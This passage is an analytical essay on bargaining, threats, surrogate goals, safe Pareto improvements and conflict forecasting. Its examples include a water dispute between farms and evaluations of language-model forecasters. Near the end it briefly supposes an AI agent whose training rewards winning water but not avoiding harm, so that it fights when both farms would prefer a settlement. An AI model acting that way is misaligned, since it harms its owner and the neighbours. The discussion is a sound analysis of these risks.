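A could instead forecast what B would do if B believed that its stance had no effect on A. A would then draw if B were an ordinary neighbour, even one with guards, because B would accept, and hold if B's crops were dying, because B would resist. If A could tell the two kinds of neighbour apart perfectly, there would be no clashes and B would have no reason to pretend.

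A doesn't need to detect every pretender. If it detects them with probability x, hiring guards is worth 3(1 − x), so pretending stops being profitable when x reaches 2/3, the same threshold as for random resistance. But if A mistakes only one true resister in ten for a pretender, clashes occur in 2% of seasons instead of 13%.

The difficulty is defining what counts as pretending. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a threat as announcing a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. Applying this description requires a baseline, an account of what would have happened without the threat, and people disagree about which baseline to use.

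Suppose farmers whose wells are running dry sit down in front of A's pumps to change A's mind, and would stay at home if they thought A couldn't be persuaded. A checker that ignores every reaction meant to influence it would ignore them, along with strikes and boycotts. But it would give way to a neighbour who attacks out of pure spite, because that attack doesn't depend on how A responds.

Using what usually happens as the baseline doesn't work well either. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick showed this with the example of a slave whose owner beats him every day. If the owner proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour, this is an offer compared with what usually happens and a threat compared with what morality requires. On the river, B might have closed A's channel every August for years, without any right to do so, and now propose to leave it open if A holds back in July.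 Whether B is extorting water or selling a concession depends on who was entitled to what. Baumann likewise finds it hard to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides.

B can also act before the baseline starts. If A gives way only to neighbours with dying crops, B can plant a crop in the spring that needs a lot of water. By July its need is real, and B would resist regardless of what it believed about A. A check that goes back only to July would therefore find a sincere grievance. Checking back to the spring would reveal the manoeuvre, but may also wrongly implicate a farmer who has grown rice there for thirty years.

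### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Some proposals try to make threats harmless when carried out, without making them less profitable. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named them in 2017. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that somebody will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice is as likely to pay as before, but if she refuses, the result is a harmless sphere.

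In the river example, A could respond to B's threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to B's threat to spend $100 wrecking the pumps. Both threats would then work equally well and cost B the same, so B should be willing to make the harmless one. If A refuses and B carries out that threat, the pumps survive.

A surrogate goal helps only against threats. A neighbour that closes the channel because its crops need the water gains nothing from burning money instead. In the example, when A resists at random, it fights only neighbours of this kind, so a surrogate goal would prevent none of those clashes. It would help if A faced neighbours who threatened it despite its policy, because they misjudged the policy or had more to gain than A realised.

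Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, such as one in which a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or face damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. They wanted the models to give in equally often in both versions. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples worked well, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

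The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the experiments did not test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat. Before the researchers told them not to, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. This incidental finding matters for any checker built on a language model.

B also has to believe that A cares about the surrogate. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people judge what an agent cares about largely from what it does. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect what A does unless somebody makes a threat, so B has little reason to believe A cares about it. A may also not know how much B would have to give up for each threat. A can make the harmless threat against the surrogate more attractive to B by giving in to it more readily, but this weakens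 A's bargaining position.

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both raise one, and if both also make demands, there is a war. The countries could instead order their commissions to go unarmed and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same strategic problem as before and should make demands in the same cases, but nobody would die when both did.

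Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every party at least as well off as before, however the commissions would have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. They also assume that the commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instruction must also be binding, visible to the other, and conditional on the other giving the same one. Otherwise either country could gain by sending an army against an unarmed opponent.

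Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply this to a version of Chicken in which the players can also pay each other. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede unprompted, because swerving is always better for them. But 8 is more than the players' combined payoff from any other outcome, so they can agree that the second player will concede and that they will divide the 8 between them.

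| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same. In both versions, a player is indifferent between daring and swerving if the other dares one time in six. Nobody does worse in any row, and the players don't have to agree on who would have won. Collisions can still happen under the agreement, because if both players dare, they commit to a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision.

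This approach is weakest in assuming that people will play the new game as they would have played the old one. If A and B know that a clash will do less harm, both may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, compares this in a research agenda to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It suggests joining an agreement only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been without it. This condition is hard to check, because nobody can observe what the other side would otherwise have demanded. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt.

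*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers agents that act through computer programs which can read each other. Each program bargains as it would have anyway, then switches to an outcome better for both if the bargaining fails and the other program is of the same type. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents would individually choose such programs if certain assumptions about their beliefs held and each could verify how the other's program would have responded to different ones. Two AI systems might be able to verify this, while a farm and its human neighbour could use something simpler, such as a promise not to hire guards, which either side can check by looking. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises of this sort, where anyone watching the game can detect a breach.

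### Keeping forecasts secret

Keeping the forecasts secret does not help A if B already knows that guards make A hold. A would also have to hide its rule, and B can discover the rule by testing it.

Suppose B expects to deal with A for ten seasons and hires guards in the first as a test. If A draws, B gets 0 instead of 1 and stops the test. If A holds, B gains 2 in that season and in each of the other nine. B risks losing 1 to gain 20, so the test is worth making if B thinks the chance that A will hold is above 1 in 21. With only one season, that chance would have to be above 1 in 3. Secrecy therefore protects A best against strangers it meets only once, provided they don't talk to each other.

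Hiding the rule also makes the other remedies harder to use. Random resistance deters B only if B knows that A may use it, and a fee or a surrogate goal has no effect if nobody knows about it. In Assurance, B may post guards out of fear if it doesn't know that A holds back. An insurer or a regulator can't check a secret forecast unless A shows it to them in confidence.

### What people with real grievances lose

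If A can't tell pretenders from true resisters, it has to treat them alike. Let h be the probability that A holds when it sees guards, and c the cost of taking a hostile stance. Pretending is worth 3h − c and accepting is worth 1, so threats don't pay as long as h is at most (1 + c)/3. That is also a limit on how often A can give way to people who mean it:

| Cost of a hostile stance | Most often A can give way | Seasons with a clash |
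|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% |

In the top row, farmers with dying crops get their way one time in three and fight the rest of the time. In the bottom row, they always get their way if they pay, but those who can't pay are left out. No choice of h avoids both problems. The other remedies shift the loss instead to people without a permit, or to people whose protest A takes for a manoeuvre.

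A can do better only with evidence that pretenders can't easily produce. For instance, an inspector could measure the soil and report whose crops are at risk. A would then respond to the harm its pumping does rather than the fight it might cause. This would also help farmers who have dying crops but no money for guards. They won't resist, so under the original rule the checker forecasts no conflict and A draws the water.

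## What the forecasting of wars shows

Several research groups publish forecasts of war every month, and their past forecasts can be compared with what happened. Political scientists have also questioned whether a foreseeable war can happen at all, because war does so much damage that two sides who saw one coming should settle beforehand.

### The settlement both sides prefer

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states that have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30 to war.

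Such splits exist even if one side is much stronger. If North would win 80% of the time, war is worth $60 to North and nothing to South, so both prefer any split that gives North between $60 and $100 to war. In general, if North would win with probability p, and war would cost North a and South b as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives North a share between p − a and p + b. The more a war would cost, the wider this range is. An imbalance of power affects how much each side gets, but it doesn't explain why they would fight.

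Fearon concludes that to explain war between rational states, we have to know what keeps them from reaching one of these settlements. He considers three possibilities.

The states may have private information about their armies or their willingness to fight. If each is certain that it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 satisfies both. They could compare what they know, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

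The two sides may also face a commitment problem, in which both prefer a settlement to war but one would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it.

Finally, the stake may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually compensate each other with money, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because two states could draw lots for a throne if each could rely on the loser to accept the result.

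### Whether a war can be foreseen

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts private information as the main explanation of war. Both sides adjust their offers and demands to what they can observe about each other, so if North sees South's army growing, it demands less. Only North's misjudgements can then lead to war, and North would already have corrected any it could foresee. Gartzke compares North to an archer who has allowed for everything that usually affects the arrow, so that the remaining misses are unpredictable. On this argument, researchers might become good at forecasting crises, but would probably do little better than chance at forecasting which crises become wars.

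In Gartzke's numerical example, war still costs North $20, but only South knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. North makes one demand, which South either accepts or answers with war. For South, war is worth $50 minus that cost, so it accepts a demand for $65 if the cost is at least $15.

Gartzke thought that North would do best by demanding what an average South would just accept, which is $75 here. War would then follow half the time. Four years later, Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the calculation, which had left out North's own cost of fighting:

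| North's demand | Chance of war | North's average result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0% | $50.00 |
| $55 | 10% | $52.50 |
| $65 | 30% | $54.50 |
| $75 | 50% | $52.50 |

North's best demand is $65, and the chance of war is 30%. If South's highest possible cost is C dollars, and C is at least 20, North's best demand is 40 + C/2 dollars and the chance of war is 1/2 − 10/C. If C is 25, for example, the chance is 10%.

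Coletta and Gartzke point out that this makes the theory harder to test, because researchers no longer have a single figure to look for. The correction also weakens the original conclusion, because the chance of war now depends on North's cost and on how uncertain North is about South's. An outsider who could estimate both might correctly say that one crisis has a 10% chance of ending in war and another 30%, even though North still wouldn't know which kind of South it faced.

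A forecaster who knew South's cost of fighting could not publish it without changing the outcome. Suppose the cost is $5, and North, not knowing this, demands $65 and South fights. If the forecaster had revealed the cost first and North had believed it, North would have demanded $55 or slightly less, South would have accepted, and a forecast of war would have been wrong. A forecast that South would fight over a demand for $65 would still be true. A forecast of a 30% chance of war from someone who knew no more than North would also still hold, because North would learn nothing new from it.

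Commitment problems allow wars that everybody can foresee. Suppose North and South have to divide $100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all the money that remains. North has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance from next year, because South is building up its army. War costs each side $20.

If North attacks now, it gets $480 on average (half of $1,000, minus $20). If it waits, it can get at most $100 this year. South could then win $790 on average by fighting for the remaining $900, so it would never leave North more than $110. Waiting is worth at most $210 to North, so it attacks. Both sides would prefer $500 each to a war worth $480 each, but South can't commit to keep paying once it is strong. Neither side is hiding anything, and a published forecast of war would be accurate. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack also involves a commitment problem,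 because neither side can commit to not striking first.

Gartzke replied to this objection that such wars must be rare. If nothing but fighting can settle the matter, the war will be long and ruinous, which gives both sides more reason to avoid it. The stronger side might also pay in advance, though in the example it can't, because the first year's $100 is all there is to pay with. Gartzke gives no count and says he is simply asserting that these wars are rare. He also notes that commitment problems seem more prominent in civil wars. Powell thinks commitment problems may help explain wars that private information doesn't explain well. Gartzke's argument therefore limits how well some wars can be forecast, but it doesn't show that wars in general are unpredictable.

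### Old conflicts and new ones

Forecasters are much better at predicting outbreaks of conflict in countries with recent violence than in peaceful ones. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) studies monthly outbreaks in more than 190 countries, counting any death from armed conflict after a peaceful month as an outbreak. The monthly risk of another outbreak is close to 40% right after a conflict ends and about 0.2% after ten peaceful years. Almost 90% of outbreaks occur within two years of earlier violence.

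Their system combines this history with the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. They measure its accuracy by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen month before continued peace. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. In tests covering 2005 to 2020, the scores were these:

| Information used | All outbreaks | After ten peaceful years |
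|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Data on past violence is enough to get the high overall score, but it is almost useless for countries that have been peaceful for a decade. News coverage helps in those countries, including coverage of subjects other than violence. Articles about trade and the economy, for instance, become less common before an outbreak.

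Even a score of 0.79 leads to many false alarms when outbreaks are so rare. A system with that score might catch half of all outbreaks but also raise the alarm in 13% of the months that no outbreak follows. If the risk of an outbreak is 0.2% a month, only about one alarm in 130 would be correct.

The best-known public system is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It forecasts deaths in armed conflict by country and, for some regions, by grid squares about 55 kilometres across at the equator. The difficulty depends on the scale. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries, or 40% of the total, had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. But *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Africa and the Middle East, fewer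 than 0.4% of squares had a recorded death in an average month. A system that always forecast no deaths there would be useless, even though it would be right more than 99.6% of the time.

VIEWS held a competition in which research teams forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 and stated how uncertain they were. PRIO reported that the organisers' own benchmark model, Conflictology, was leading at both the national and the local level in February 2025. Mittermaier and colleagues' models were closest behind it at the local level, even though they had consistently beaten benchmarks based on past violence in tests on data from 2018 to 2023.

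More complicated models achieve some gains. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the pattern of past violence in space and time. It was better than the 2020 version of VIEWS at ranking violent places above peaceful ones, although VIEWS also used political and economic data. But a forecast of no change remained competitive with both on squared error.

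Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024) found in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* that different systems largely agree on which countries are at the highest risk. This agreement is only weak evidence that the systems can predict new wars, because a list of recent conflicts would contain many of the same countries.

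The forecasting record fits Gartzke's view fairly well but doesn't test it directly. Mueller and Rauh's scores mostly measure how well their system separates troubled countries from calm ones, while Gartzke's claim is about which crises turn into wars. The system detected a deep political crisis in Lesotho in 2014, but no armed conflict followed in the data they used. It missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020. A direct test would include only countries already in crisis and measure how well the forecasts identified those that went on to fight.

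### Forecasts from language models

Forecasting whether an existing conflict will get worse comes somewhat closer to that test. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two language models whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. The 660 cases came from 22 countries, and deaths exceeded that threshold in a fifth of them.

Nemkova scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of escalations a forecaster predicts with the share of its warnings that prove correct. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one that always predicted escalation would get 0.333 here. GPT-4o also got 0.333, and Llama-3.3 got 0.374. A simple regression that used recent violence but not the country's identity got 0.402.

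The models had received only the country's name and the dates, so the regression had an advantage. But when Nemkova gave them the number of conflict events in each of the previous three months, the models' scores fell to 0.168 and 0.252. Without those numbers, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage per conflict event. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. The models seem to have classified countries as violent or peaceful instead of tracking how each situation was changing.

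Giving a model more evidence and a method for using it can improve its forecasts somewhat. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested 14-day forecasts on 310 cases from five countries in conflict. Llama's F1 score rose from 0.278 when it answered once to 0.379 when it first named its main source of uncertainty and then followed a matching instruction, such as comparing conflicting sources.

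Escalation occurred in 21% of these cases, so always predicting it would have scored 0.347. The improved method identified more escalations, but its probabilities were no more accurate than the base rate. After the researchers adjusted the models' stated confidence to fit the observed frequencies, both methods had an average squared error of about 0.166, the same as a constant forecast of 21%.

These results show that a model can contain a lot of information about a conflict and still forecast it poorly, which is a reason to test any language model before using it as a conflict checker. They don't show what current AI can do, because both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

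### When a warning is worth acting on

Mueller and Rauh also calculate how accurate forecasts have to be for prevention to save more than it costs. Their hypothetical policymaker intervenes wherever the forecast risk is above a set level. They assume that an outbreak costs $100 billion, that a month's intervention costs $1 billion, and that intervention prevents one in four of the outbreaks that would otherwise occur.

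If the risk is q, intervening saves 0.25 × q × $100 billion on average. This is more than $1 billion if q is above 4%. If interventions work only one time in twenty, q has to be above 20%. Using their system's actual forecasts, Mueller and Rauh find that the thresholds with the lowest total cost are close to these figures:

| Interventions that work | Best threshold | Interventions a month | Saving, 2005–2020 |
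|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 4.7% | about 25 | $13 trillion |
| 1 in 20 | about 20% | about 10 | $1 trillion |

The two success rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them. Mueller and Rauh say that good estimates are hard to find because nobody systematically measures prevention outside countries with a history of conflict. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) reports returns of $26 to $75 per dollar spent in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in countries with it, but these figures also come from a model rather than from measured savings.

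Foreign involvement could provoke a conflict, but the 2021 model assumes that an unnecessary intervention only wastes money. If intervening provoked a conflict in one of every twenty countries that would have stayed peaceful, the break-even risk would rise from 4% to 20%. It would rise by the same amount if interventions worked only one time in twenty.

Mueller and Rauh's model assumes that the risk of conflict doesn't react to the forecast or to the prospect of intervention. They acknowledge that published forecasts might change what local or foreign actors believe, and so become self-fulfilling or self-defeating. The model also leaves out manipulation. If a government wants the money or troops that an intervention brings, and its risk is just below the threshold for intervention, it gains by looking less stable.

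### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

Mueller and Rauh estimate that, at the 4.7% threshold, 16 in every 100 interventions would come just before an outbreak if the interventions had no effect. If interventions work one time in four, they prevent 4 of those 16 outbreaks, and the policymaker sees 12 cases with an outbreak and 88 without one. The policymaker can't tell the 4 successes from the 84 false alarms, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Lesotho counts as a false alarm in Mueller and Rauh's data, and would have counted as one even if mediators had prevented a war there.

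Forecasts look worse as prevention becomes more effective. Suppose 16 of 100 cases would lead to an outbreak without intervention. The policymaker intervenes in all 100, believing that interventions work one time in four, but they actually work three times in four, so 4 outbreaks occur. If the forecaster retrains on these records without allowing for the interventions, the forecast risk for such cases falls to 4%. That is below the policymaker's threshold for intervening, so the interventions stop and outbreaks return to 16 in 100.

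Separate forecasts of what happens with and without intervention would avoid this error. But, as with A's checker, the forecasts for the option not taken would go untested unless the policymaker withheld help at random and let some wars happen.

A less drastic method is to compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, since they should be alike except for the intervention. If the risk is 4.7% and intervention cuts it by a quarter, the policymaker would need about 2,300 cases on each side for the expected difference to exceed two standard errors. At 25 interventions a month, collecting them would take more than seven years even if every case were close to the threshold.

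### Whether published forecasts have changed anything

No study appears to have measured whether a published war forecast changed what the warring parties did. The closest evidence is about who uses the forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, lists the British, German and Canadian governments as users. Users of a United Nations data platform downloaded VIEWS datasets more than 5,500 times in 2025. But PRIO says that political sensitivities usually prevent it from learning how governments use the forecasts, and that it cannot find out which decisions follow from them.

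Publishing forecasts may have an effect despite this lack of evidence. The effect would be hard to detect for the same reason that successful prevention is. A fair test would compare troop movements, negotiations and violence in similar places, some with published forecasts and some with forecasts that the researchers kept private.

Forecasts may have little effect on the parties to a conflict, because the systems rely mainly on past violence and news reports, which governments and rebels usually know about already. A forecast could still matter if it led outsiders to send money or peacekeepers, or if each side took it as a sign of what the other now expected.

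People who want to change a forecast may also find it easier to alter the evidence than the conflict. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that maps the fighting in Ukraine, disclosed that somebody had made an unauthorised edit to its map. The betting site Polymarket used the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture particular towns. The edit showed a Russian advance at Myrnohrad around the time a bet on that town was due to be settled, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

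Forecasting systems are exposed to the same kind of tampering. In Mueller and Rauh's system, the most important predictor is the time since the last death in battle. One invented death in a country that had been peaceful for ten years would make it look like a country just emerging from conflict, where the risk is close to 40% instead of 0.2%. The system also uses the news and the time since larger outbreaks, so the forecast might not rise that far, but it only has to pass 4.7% to trigger an intervention. Concealing a death would lower the forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues say that governments sometimes deliberately misreport the social and economic data that forecasters use. They also cite research that found the details of recorded violence reasonably accurate, but it is much harder to tell how much violence goes unrecorded.

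False reports may be hardest to catch where there are few other reports to check them against. Nemkova counted English-language news articles per recorded conflict event and found 63.9 for Israel and 0.29 for Myanmar.

### From states to everyday disputes

Fearon's basic argument applies to any dispute in which both sides lose something by fighting. On the river, A and B could share the spare water, take turns or pay each other. A checker that considers only whether to draw or hold treats the water as if it could not be divided. It would do better to forecast B's response to several offers, such as drawing half the water or paying for all of it.

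A may also lose little by avoiding risk when it can adjust its demands. In the corrected example, North's best demand carries a 30% chance of war. If North limits the chance to 10%, it demands $55, and its average result falls only from $54.50 to $52.50. An agent that can choose only between demanding $65 and giving up everything would lose far more by being cautious.

Commitment problems should be less serious for an everyday agent. No higher authority can enforce agreements between states, whereas two farms can usually sign a contract and enforce it in court. Private information remains a problem, because B still gains by seeming readier to fight than it is. Gartzke's argument may therefore apply better to ordinary disputes than the objection to it does.

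Fearon's argument also assumes that whoever decides to fight suffers the harm from fighting. He deliberately sets aside leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer. An AI agent could be in a similar position to those leaders if its training rewards it for getting water but not for avoiding harm to its owner or the neighbours. It might then fight even when both farms would prefer a settlement.

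The record on new wars suggests that A's checker will be better with neighbours who have fought before than with those who never have. But everyday disputes are far more common than wars, and most do much less damage. A company that runs thousands of self-driving cars could collect 2,300 comparable encounters quickly and test some of its forecasts by trying different manoeuvres where a mistake would cause only a short delay. A farm with one dispute a season, however, would have as little data as a forecaster of wars.

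The lack of a measured reaction to war forecasts gives little reassurance about a conflict checker. Governments that read VIEWS still decide for themselves, so a change in the forecast may not change what they do. A's checker determines what A does, so B has a definite reason to influence it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on a fund that would operate more like A's rule, using conflict forecasts to help trigger early aid against food crises. The fund had not yet started, according to PRIO's 2026 report. Once it does, researchers could check whether reports of violence become more frequent in places just below the level that releases the money.
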